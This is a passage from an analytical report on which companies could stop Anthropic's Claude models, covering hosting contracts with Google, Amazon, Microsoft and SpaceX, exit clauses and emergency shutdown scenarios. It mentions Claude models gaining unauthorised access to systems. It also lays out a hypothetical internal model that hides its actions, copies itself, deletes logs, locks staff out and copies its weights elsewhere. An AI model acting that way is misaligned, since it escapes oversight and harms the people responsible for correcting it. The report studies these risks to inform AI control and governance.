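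Anthropic would find it harder to replace Google's software. TPUs need software that translates a model's arithmetic into instructions for the chip. Google has made some of it open source, including the widely used XLA compiler, but Anthropic would still depend on Google for low-level components and for support with new generations of chips. There is no published evidence that Google can disable a leased TPU remotely. If Google withdrew support, the installed software would probably keep working for a while, but over time faults would go unfixed and Anthropic would be slower to adopt new chips.

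Google could also end up renting a building that houses Anthropic's machines. It has promised to cover part of the investors' losses at the five sites if Fluidstack stops paying rent, and at Lake Mariner it can pay the missed rent and take over Fluidstack's lease. Google could do this even if Anthropic had done nothing wrong. Whether it could then make Anthropic leave would depend on the contract between Anthropic and Fluidstack.

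Leasing probably gives Anthropic more control over day-to-day operations and makes a sudden cut-off by Google less damaging. The benefit for safety is less clear. If Anthropic refused to withdraw a dangerous model, a cloud host could at least stop the copies on its own machines, but a lessor might have no right to interfere as long as Anthropic paid its rent. The government or the courts would then have to act through Anthropic or the companies running the buildings.

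### Google as supplier, shareholder and competitor

Google sells its own Gemini models to many of the customers Anthropic wants. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's prospectus names Google as both a cloud provider and a competitor. If Google cut off Anthropic's computing, it could use the freed TPUs for Gemini and might win some of Anthropic's customers.

A deliberate cut-off would also put about $16.5 billion a year of Google's cloud revenue at risk and damage a shareholding worth more than $100 billion. Google makes money from the leased chips too. Its finance chief told analysts that agreements to sell TPU hardware count towards its cloud backlog, the revenue it has under contract but hasn't yet earned. Cutting Anthropic off would be a poor commercial decision unless Gemini gained enormously from its absence.

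Like Amazon, Google could more plausibly use its position as a supplier in small ways, such as giving its own researchers the first batch of a new TPU. Anthropic would struggle to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary shortage, and could treat the delay as a breach only if Google had promised firm delivery dates.

In 2024 the CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. That finding predates the 2026 agreements, so it doesn't show whether Google has gained influence since. Anthropic's commitment to Google is now tens of times the $3 billion that FTC staff reported, but Anthropic also has more suppliers and investors than it did then.

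Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's roles as chip supplier and financing partner create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing. Broadcom is also developing custom chips with OpenAI, and Epoch AI reports that Broadcom and its financial partners want AI XPV Platform to supply both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anthropic defaulted and Broadcom took over a lease, the capacity might go to one of Anthropic's competitors. For now Broadcom has little reason to want that, because it expects Anthropic to be its largest AI computing customer in 2027.

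## Microsoft and SpaceX as hosts of Claude

Anthropic also rents computers from Microsoft and from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The Microsoft contract, like those with Amazon and Google, is long-term and hard for Anthropic to leave. After a minimum period, either party can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. No other host that Anthropic names is publicly known to have such a right.

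### Microsoft's contract

In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. Sean reports from the amended prospectus that a year later the purchase had grown to at least $44.9 billion, to be spent between November 2026 and June 2033. That averages about $6.7 billion a year, well below the Amazon and Google minimums.

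Anthropic can cancel the contract if Microsoft breaches it, and can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. The second right could soon matter, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late. As with Amazon and Google, the published summaries describe Anthropic's termination rights but not Microsoft's.

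Microsoft has much less control over Claude than over OpenAI's models, which it is licensed to run through 2032. No published term gives it a similar licence to Claude, and Anthropic itself runs the versions of Claude sold in Microsoft's Foundry catalogue. If Anthropic withdrew a model, Microsoft would probably have no copy to keep running. Microsoft's shares in Anthropic are also unlikely to help it keep the model available, since they are presumably non-voting, like Amazon's.

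### Renting from a competitor

SpaceX came to host Claude because Musk had chips to spare. He had folded his AI company, xAI, into SpaceX. xAI built a data centre called Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its model, Grok, and later moved the training to a newer site, Colossus 2. An analyst quoted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. Anthropic was short of chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had been growing at a rate of 80 times a year in the first quarter of 2026, according to *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026).

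Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would take all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. Its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, available within the month. The capacity was to serve Claude's paying subscribers, and Anthropic doubled some usage limits the same day. SpaceX supplies machines on which Anthropic runs its own service and, unlike Amazon, doesn't sell Claude to its own customers.

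Anthropic gave no price or end date, but SpaceX disclosed both two weeks later when it filed to go public. According to a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The agreements also covered part of Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments over the full three years, but because of the notice clause, neither company had committed to anything close to that total.

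### Musk's six-month lease

In late May Musk described the deal as much shorter, writing on X that it was a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him saying that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". He wrote that SpaceX would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but might need the chips back if computing became "super tight". In June he added that the deal might be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, or might end, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

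*Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*, in The Standard, pointed out that SpaceX's filing had not mentioned a six-month lease. The final prospectus of 12 June gave a third version, in which either party could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the shortest possible lease and then counted the notice period twice. If so, the prospectus and his posts describe the same contract. Nobody at either company has confirmed this, and the prospectus is the more reliable source.

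### Why SpaceX didn't file the contract

SpaceX left the Anthropic agreements out of its public filings, relying on the exemption for ordinary business contracts. The exemption doesn't cover a contract on which the company is "substantially dependent", and on 29 May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes from the answer SpaceX's lawyers sent three days later.

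SpaceX argued that it didn't depend on Anthropic, because chips were so scarce that it could easily find another customer or use the capacity for its own models. It also cited the exit clause, which let either party leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences". SpaceX called that right "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement". It had negotiated for the clause partly to keep this flexibility.

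The letter is the best public evidence that SpaceX can leave the agreement without paying a penalty or proving that Anthropic did anything wrong. But SpaceX had a reason to make leaving sound easy, since that kept the contract out of public view. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the contract also includes a right to suspend Anthropic's service or any term about dangerous models.

The argument about dependence looked weaker by the autumn. SpaceX reported that one unnamed client, "Customer B", supplied 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the client as Anthropic, citing one unnamed source. That put Anthropic ahead of the US government, long SpaceX's main source of income. SpaceX's right to leave the agreement doesn't show that it could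 afford to do so.

### The October terms and the earliest exit dates

In late September, Reuters reported from Anthropic's draft filing that the lab might pay SpaceX up to $84.5 billion, as relayed by 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October raised this to $120.5 billion, under several agreements that the companies had signed and amended since May. The monthly fee would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) emphasises that the total is a maximum and that the companies can reduce or cancel it under certain conditions.

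The notice period stayed at 90 days, but the companies pushed back the date when it starts to apply. Anthropic told investors that the agreements have "initial non-cancelable periods", one ending in January 2027 and the other in March 2027. After the initial period, either party may cancel on 90 days' written notice.

Anthropic gave only the months, so each exit date is a range. Notice in January would end an agreement between 1 April and 1 May, and notice in March would end it between 30 May and 29 June. The table's dates for Musk's version and the June prospectus assume that the lease began on 6 May 2026.

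| Account of the terms | Minimum period before notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first public filing, 20 May | None mentioned | 90 days after notice |
| Musk on X, late May | 180 days | End of January 2027 |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June | Three months | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October: agreement fixed until January | Until January 2027 | 1 April to 1 May 2027 |
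| Anthropic's prospectus, October: agreement fixed until March | Until March 2027 | 30 May to 29 June 2027 |

(These dates follow the usual reading, that nobody can give notice until the fixed period is over. If the contracts let a party send notice earlier, to take effect when the period ends, the exits could come up to 90 days sooner.)

If both agreements ended on the earliest dates in the table, Anthropic would pay at most about $19 billion from December onwards, and most of the $120.5 billion would never be paid. The later dates give Anthropic some security through the winter, but also stop it from leaving. It's unclear which company asked for them. Musk said in May that SpaceX wanted the term to be short, so either SpaceX changed its mind or Anthropic got something in return for paying more.

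Anthropic may be the one to end the SpaceX agreements. It told investors that it had used $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, that this cost "significantly more" than capacity under its longer contracts, and that it plans to replace such capacity as its own dedicated sites open. It didn't name the supplier, but the sum is almost exactly what SpaceX earned from Customer B. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) assumes that SpaceX is the first host Anthropic would drop. It also points out that the SpaceX agreements could end well before much of the replacement capacity exists. Anthropic has $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or can still be terminated, and it expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027.

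### "Reclaim the compute"

Musk also claimed a right that would depend on how Claude behaves. Shortly after the May announcement, he wrote on X that SpaceX would rent computers to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. He added that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a company's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the post.

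No published term supports this. The companies' announcement didn't include the condition, and Euronews (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract. Roytburg found the same. The termination passages that SpaceX and Anthropic later published describe the 90-day exit and don't mention harm.

Musk may have been referring to that exit. SpaceX needs no reason to leave, so it could leave because it thought Claude was harming people. But then his "right to reclaim" would add nothing to the notice clause, and SpaceX couldn't have used it during the fixed periods. Or he may have been roughly describing a separate clause on harmful use, like those in ordinary cloud contracts. He may also have made up the condition that day to answer critics who remembered him calling Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" three months earlier.

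Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and calls the arrangement "a new form of supply chain risk". His presumption is a fair reading of the post, which names no other judge. A written contract would normally be less one-sided. It might require SpaceX to have reasonable grounds, give Anthropic time to fix the problem, or send disputes to a court or an arbitrator. If SpaceX does have sole discretion, Anthropic accepted a remarkable term from a competitor, though it was very short of chips at the time.

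SpaceX would also have trouble knowing what Claude was doing. Anthropic runs the service, and a host in that position can't ordinarily read the traffic. SpaceX would have to rely on news reports, the government or Anthropic's own disclosures.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. SpaceX could have called this harm to humanity if it had wanted a reason to reclaim the chips. Instead, it kept doing business with Anthropic, and the two companies were still amending their agreements in October. Either Musk's threshold for harm is much higher, or he did not want to apply it to a customer paying more than $1 billion a month.

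Musk's opinion of Anthropic had also improved by then. In July, an X user suggested that he could cripple Anthropic by using its dependence on his computers. Musk replied that this was "not my style" and called Anthropic the current leader in AI, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026). Neither this reply nor his earlier threat binds SpaceX. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80 percent chance of surviving two years. He attributed the remaining risk less to "the actual provision" than to Musk's history of changing his mind.

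### What Claude would lose

If SpaceX took back its machines, Claude would stay online through Anthropic's other hosts. Subscribers would probably notice the lost capacity first, because Anthropic had assigned Colossus 1 to them.

The loss would still be large. If all $5.0 billion of short-term computing came from SpaceX, then SpaceX accounted for about half of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Its share of capacity would be smaller, since Anthropic pays more per unit for SpaceX's computing. Whether the other hosts could replace it in time would depend on how much spare capacity they had.

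To serve Claude from Memphis, Anthropic has to keep copies of the model's weights on SpaceX's machines. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic could move its work and delete the copies. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off without warning, SpaceX, a competitor, would still have disks with Claude's weights on them. SpaceX would have no known right to use the weights, and Anthropic has presumably encrypted them, but the risk is greater than with a data centre owned by a company that has no models of its own.

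### An exit right and an emergency stop

The 90-day exit would be nearly useless in an emergency. Suppose that in mid-December 2026 SpaceX learned that a new Claude model was helping criminals shut down hospital computers. Under the published terms, SpaceX couldn't give notice on any of the capacity until January, and Anthropic could keep using some of the machines until at least 30 May. The exit also doesn't apply to a particular model, so Anthropic could move the dangerous one to another host the same week and use SpaceX's chips for something harmless until the lease ended.

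An emergency stop would have to work within hours, apply to the model that caused the problem and, ideally, be easy to reverse if the alarm proved false. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 came close to this, since other Claude models kept running and Fable 5 soon returned. SpaceX has no published right to do anything similar.

SpaceX could physically disconnect Anthropic's machines in Memphis at any time, but that would breach the contract unless an unpublished clause allowed it. A judge might hesitate to order the machines back on if the model really was attacking hospitals. But if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, SpaceX would have shut down a competitor's service without a legal right, and could owe enormous damages.

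The exit right does more to give SpaceX bargaining power than to make anyone safer. From early 2027 SpaceX can threaten to give notice whenever it wants a higher price, and Musk has already said that a renewal might cost more. The threat would be strongest while Anthropic's replacement capacity was unfinished. Anthropic can make the same threat. At $3.1 billion a month, its payments would total $9.3 billion a quarter, close to half of SpaceX's revenue if SpaceX's other sales stayed at their third-quarter level.

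### Rival hosts and shareholder hosts

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic, but SpaceX isn't known to own any. A shareholder that cut Anthropic off would damage its own investment. SpaceX would lose only the rent, and it told the SEC that it could easily find another tenant. Google, which is already a tenant, pays SpaceX about $920 million a month, according to Stanciuc.

SpaceX might also gain from the cut-off itself. It could train Grok on the returned chips while Anthropic had to ration Claude. Musk said he wanted a short lease because SpaceX might need the chips back.

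The difference is easy to exaggerate, because the shareholders compete with Anthropic too, and Google's Gemini models are probably a bigger threat to Claude than Grok is. The rent SpaceX receives has also grown from $1.25 billion a month in June, when its lawyers wrote to the SEC, to $3.1 billion, which would be far harder to replace. Finding another customer for that much might take a while even in a chip shortage. For now, the income probably protects Anthropic about as well as a shareholding would, but that protection could end quickly if demand for chips rose again or SpaceX found a better use for them.

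A rival is more likely than a shareholder to act against a dangerous model, because it has less to lose. It is also more likely to stop a safe model and call it dangerous. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these two cases apart under a condition as loose as "harm humanity", especially if the same person ran the competing lab and judged the harm. A shareholder has a reason to play down a real danger in a model that makes its shares valuable. Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned officials about Fable 5 despite his company's stake, but there is no report that Amazon itself tried to stop the model.

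## Who could stop the model in an emergency

Who could take a dangerous model offline depends on who wants it stopped and whose machines it runs on. A lab might want to withdraw a model that a cloud company is still serving, a cloud company might want to stop a model that the lab insists on keeping online, or the dangerous model might be one that the lab uses only internally. No published contract deals directly with any of these situations. Most of the evidence comes from how the services work and from two occasions in 2026 when the US government pressured the companies.

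### The lab wants its own model offline

Suppose Anthropic learns in December 2026 that a certain phrasing gets a released Claude model to explain how to make a dangerous virus. Its staff might find this in their own tests, in the traffic to Anthropic's services, or in the data Google shares from the copy it runs. But Anthropic can't see the prompts on Bedrock, so if the phrasing spread first among AWS's customers, AWS would have to spot it. AWS staff can read whatever the classifiers flag, though a phrasing that works on the model may well get past the classifiers too.

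Anthropic could shut off the model on its own API and apps within minutes. It could do the same in Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, where it runs Claude itself. It would have to ask AWS and Google to switch off the copies on Bedrock and Google Cloud.

The best evidence that a lab can't access a copy of its model that someone else operates comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In early 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, partly because it was easy to deploy on networks powered by AWS, a defence official told Defense One (2026). In February Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, largely on the theory that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after delivery.

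Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, denied this in a court filing. He wrote that the company had no remote "kill switch" and that its staff couldn't log into a military system to disable a model. He added that Anthropic could send updates only if the government and its cloud provider, AWS, both approved (*Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war*, 2026, a copy of a WIRED article). Anthropic made the same argument to an appeals court in a 96-page filing in April (Newsday, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company also said it couldn't see what the Pentagon did with the model.

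Anthropic had a motive for saying so, since it was trying to prove that it posed no threat. But the government conceded this, even though its case depended on the opposite. In the *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026), a federal judge in California wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". This is one of the few facts about control over a hosted model that both sides of a lawsuit have accepted.

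A second court ruled against Anthropic in September without contradicting that finding. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the department's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". A lab controls a model's design before delivery and can decide what goes into the next version, but it can't access the copy that is already running.

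Classified networks are more isolated than ordinary cloud services, so the finding may not apply to Bedrock. But AWS describes the same division there, saying that the labs have no access to the accounts that run their models.

If Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw a model, AWS would probably agree. In June it acted the same day, though a government order backed that request. Some customers will have built products on the model and would object. But a host that kept selling a model after its developer had called it dangerous would risk lawsuits, and the developer might not give it the next model.

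If AWS refused, Anthropic could go to court. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but Anthropic's chances would depend on a contract that outsiders haven't seen. The model would stay available on Bedrock in the meantime.

OpenAI would find it harder to withdraw a GPT model. It would need AWS to shut down the copy on Bedrock and Microsoft to remove the model from Azure and from Microsoft products such as Copilot. No published term gives OpenAI the right to require either company to do this.

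The cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so much of the paid use of Claude could in theory continue after Anthropic had closed its own services. The share that could continue is lower than 48 percent, for two reasons. First, Anthropic counts the full price that customers pay through the clouds, including the cloud company's cut, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If the cloud companies hypothetically kept a fifth, the marketplaces would account for about 42 percent of the money Anthropic actually received. Second, the marketplaces also sell versions of Claude that Anthropic runs itself, including everything in Foundry, and Anthropic could switch those off without help. Anthropic hasn't published how the 48 percent divides between the versions it runs and the versions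 it doesn't.

### A host wants to stop it and the lab refuses

Suppose AWS becomes convinced that a Claude model is helping criminals break into banks, but Anthropic thinks the evidence is weak. AWS could have seen the problem in flagged prompts on Bedrock. It would know much less about what people were doing in Anthropic's own apps, even when those apps ran on Amazon's chips.

AWS could remove the model from Bedrock within minutes, and other Claude models there would keep working. AWS's legal position might be reasonably good. The CMA found in 2024 that Anthropic had committed to offering its models on Bedrock long term, but no published term obliges AWS to keep selling them. AWS would lose its fees on the model and annoy some customers.

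Cutting off the computers that Anthropic rents would be far more drastic, because AWS can't pick out one model on machines that Anthropic operates. It would have to freeze whole accounts, which would also stop harmless models and research. AWS has no published right to do this, so it would risk having to pay damages and losing Anthropic's spending commitment.

Neither step would take Claude offline, because Anthropic has other hosts. The table shows what Anthropic has promised the four largest cloud suppliers it names. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft figures are minimums from the amended prospectus, as Sean reports them, and the SpaceX figure is a maximum.

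| Host | Anthropic's commitment | Yearly rate | Does the host run its own copy of Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | $16.5 billion on average | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | $11.0 billion on average | Yes |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | $6.7 billion on average | None known |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, though either side can give notice from early 2027 | About $37 billion at full delivery | None known |

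Together these come to $396.7 billion, or 44 percent of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. Kahn gives "at least $389.9 billion" for the same four companies, based on the first version of the prospectus. That figure is the sum of the minimum commitments to the three cloud providers at the time and the maximum commitment to SpaceX, so "at least" doesn't apply to the SpaceX part.

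Each host has less than a third of the $396.7 billion, but its share is a poor guide to how much of Claude it could switch off.

### Why dollars don't measure running machines

Most of the money is for computers that Anthropic doesn't have yet. Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion, less than 8 percent, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Sean points out that the cloud companies must build, power and hand over each block of capacity before they can earn the revenue.

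Anthropic warned investors that capacity it has contracted for might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Cape Fear Advisors points to several conditions on this capacity in the amended prospectus. Nscale, a smaller data-centre company, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. Another supplier, Lambda, must secure a lease on a building, or $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends.

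Prices differ too. At full delivery Anthropic would pay SpaceX more per year than the averages for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined, partly because short-term capacity costs more. Under the terms of May 2026, it was to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year for the 300-odd megawatts of Colossus 1 and an undisclosed part of Colossus 2. The Amazon minimum averages $11 billion a year, and Anthropic expected to have nearly a gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips by the end of 2026. SpaceX ranks above Amazon by dollars and may well have ranked below it by electricity. (The comparison is rough, because Anthropic may spend more than the Amazon minimum, and an average over ten years says little about any one of them.)

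Even a count of megawatts would not show how much of the computing serves customers. In the first half of 2026, Kahn reports, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on producing answers for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Serving Claude took roughly a fifth of the total. If Anthropic had lost half its computing and stopped all research, the remaining half would in theory have been at least twice what it needed to serve its customers. Moving the work would take time, and some chips suit training better than serving, but a host that cut Anthropic off to stop a model would probably stop much of its research first, while the model stayed online.

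Stopping a model completely therefore takes far more companies when the lab resists. If Anthropic wants to take a Claude model offline, AWS and Google must also act. If Anthropic refuses, someone would have to persuade Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, along with companies such as Fluidstack that operate data centres that house Anthropic's leased chips. Nscale and Lambda would also have to be persuaded once their capacity opened. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. No outside cloud company could be asked to stop a model running in those.

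### How the hosts behaved in the Pentagon dispute

On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He at first suggested that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the Pentagon, so a ban that broad might have forced them to stop renting computers to Anthropic as well as selling Claude. That would have come closer to shutting Claude down than anything in the published contracts.

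The formal notice, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the notice covered customers only when they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. Microsoft said on 5 March that its lawyers had reached a similar conclusion, and Google and Amazon took the same position the next day. QOSHE's copy of an article in The Hill, *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026), quotes all three companies.

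Claude stayed on Google's Vertex AI and in Microsoft's Foundry, GitHub and Microsoft 365. Amazon kept it on Bedrock and even on GovCloud, the part of AWS reserved for government work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Lamba (2026) reported on 10 March, in *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others*, that AWS helped customers move their Pentagon work to other models.

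On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at the latest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Turning off a model takes minutes, but an organisation that has built it into its work may need months to manage without it. A cloud host that withdrew a model suddenly would hear complaints from customers with the same problem.

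The three companies did only what the notice required. They had good commercial reasons to stop there, since all three sell Claude and have invested in Anthropic. Their response suggests that a government that wants hosts to drop a model must issue a binding order to that effect, because hosts will interpret anything vaguer in their own favour. It doesn't show that they would ignore a real danger, because the Pentagon's complaint was that it didn't trust Anthropic as a supplier, and it had not said publicly that Claude was hurting anyone.

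The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was closer to a safety emergency, but Anthropic had asked AWS to act. In March, both Anthropic and the hosts wanted Claude to stay available. Neither episode tested whether a host could stop a model against Anthropic's wishes.

Court rulings have since made the widest version of the threat harder to carry out. In August, the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but can't bar its contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The September ruling in Washington left the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain in place, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Customers may be more cautious than the hosts. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the firm Blank Rome suggest that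 contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### The danger is in a model nobody outside can use

Suppose Anthropic trains a model solely to write code and run experiments for its own researchers, and the model starts to hide what it is doing. There would be no customers to complain, and the cloud host would see heavy electricity use, which is normal for AI research.

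Anthropic's staff and monitoring systems would have the best chance of noticing an emergency. Outside evaluators working inside the company might notice too, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as accepting such evaluators even if other labs don't. But Anthropic told investors that it may become less able to spot problems. Its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misbehaviour could leave models "operating outside of our intended controls". The company added that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline".

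If the staff did notice in time, they could stop the model in minutes without asking anyone. Customers wouldn't be affected, but Anthropic would lose research time, which could make the choice painful. Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI does the work of improving AI, and notes that the company expects to fall behind its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Pausing that work for a month wouldn't directly reduce sales, but Anthropic might lose its lead.

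A host can help if Anthropic loses control of its own account. A model with an administrator's password could start new copies of itself, delete logs or lock staff out. The host can freeze the account from outside, regardless of who controls the passwords. If Anthropic called AWS to request a freeze, neither company would need to argue about rights, and AWS could probably act within minutes of verifying the caller. The freeze would also stop everything else in the account, possibly including services that customers were using. If the model had already copied its weights to another host, that host would have to act as well.

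Stopping the model would be much harder if Anthropic didn't think there was a problem. A worried employee might warn AWS, but AWS would have no way to check the claim and couldn't tell which of the rented machines held the model. It is also unknown whether Anthropic's contract would let AWS suspend service over a research model that hadn't attacked anything yet. AWS would have to weigh the warning against the risk of mistakenly shutting down one of its largest customers.

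Microsoft might know slightly more about an unreleased OpenAI model if its October 2025 rights to internal models are still in force. But a right to receive a model does not by itself allow Microsoft to stop OpenAI from using it.

### The answers side by side

The table covers the three situations. "Unknown" means no published term or reliable report settles the point. Times given in minutes are inferred from who operates the machines.

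| | The lab wants a released model offline, but a cloud company runs its own copy | A host wants to stop a model and the lab refuses | The danger is in an unreleased model on rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would notice | The lab on its own services; the host on the copy it runs | The host, but only on the copy it runs | Probably only the lab, or evaluators working inside it |
| Who has the technical means | The lab for its own services; the host for its copy | The host, for its own copy and the machines it rents out | The lab; the host by freezing whole accounts |
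| Published right | None that obliges the host to comply; any unpublished right is unknown | SpaceX can end its agreements on notice; rights to suspend at all four hosts are unknown | The lab needs none; a host's right to act alone is unknown |
| How long it takes | Minutes on the lab's services; the same day on Bedrock in June 2026; unknown if the host refuses | Minutes to cut off; 90 days under SpaceX's exit, with notice possible only from early 2027; otherwise unknown | Minutes if the lab acts; unknown if the host has to be persuaded |
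| What keeps running | The host's copy, until the host agrees or a court orders it to stop | The model on every other host | Released models, unless a host freezes the accounts they share; any copies elsewhere |
| What the lab would lose | Sales of the model, and perhaps customers | A sales channel or some of its computing | Research time and perhaps its lead |
| What the host would lose | Fees and some customers' trust | Fees; if it cuts off computing unlawfully, damages and possibly the whole contract | Little if the lab asks; possible damages if it acts alone |

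Most of the gaps in the table concern hosts. A lab's power over the services it runs is fairly clear, because it follows from how those services work. Whether a host may act on its own depends on contract terms that the companies have not made public.

### One host or several

Having several independent hosts could make AI safer because more people could object to a dangerous model. A lab that has spent billions on a model may not want to believe that it is dangerous. A host may be more willing to say so, as Amazon's chief executive reportedly was about Fable 5. Using several hosts also protects the lab's own judgement, because a company that supplied all of Anthropic's computers could press Anthropic to keep a profitable model on sale.

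The argument against having more cloud companies hold their own copies is that each of them would have to agree before the model could be removed everywhere. More copies also give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

Spreading a model across more hosts makes it more likely that somebody notices a danger, but less likely that every copy is switched off quickly. Suppose four hosts each run a copy of a model and act independently. If each has a 30 percent chance of spotting a certain danger, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single host. If each is 95 percent likely to switch off its copy within an hour of a request, the chance that all four do so is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, compared with 95 percent for a single host.

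The 76 percent figure overstates the benefit, because each host sees only the traffic to its own copy of the model. Someone who split an attack between Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own API might look harmless on each, and no company would have all three sets of logs.

The hosts aren't very independent of one another either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American companies with shares in Anthropic, and in March they settled on much the same reading of the Pentagon's notice within two days. If the value of those shares made one of them slow to admit a danger, it would probably slow the others too.

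Responsibility is also harder to assign when one company trains a model and another hosts it. If the model on Bedrock helped someone commit a serious crime, AWS could correctly point out that Anthropic had trained and tested it, and Anthropic could correctly reply that it had no access to the traffic. A single company that trained, hosted and sold the model couldn't shift the blame this way, but nobody outside the company could overrule its decisions.

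On the published terms, the case against using several clouds is stronger when each cloud company runs its own copy of the model. The lab can't shut those copies down itself, and AWS, at least, doesn't share what it sees with the lab. If Anthropic instead served every customer itself, on machines rented from five companies, it could still withdraw a model everywhere in minutes. But no single host could then stop Anthropic if Anthropic made a mistake.

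Giving one host the power to stop a careless lab would fix that, but that host could also use it to hurt a competitor or demand a higher price. A narrower arrangement might keep most of the benefit. The lab could require each host to withdraw a named model within hours of a request. The hosts could agree that a documented warning from any one of them would suspend the model everywhere for a few days while outside experts reviewed the evidence. Since most of the hosts sell rival models, the agreement would also have to penalize false alarms, but not so heavily that no host ever raised a warning.
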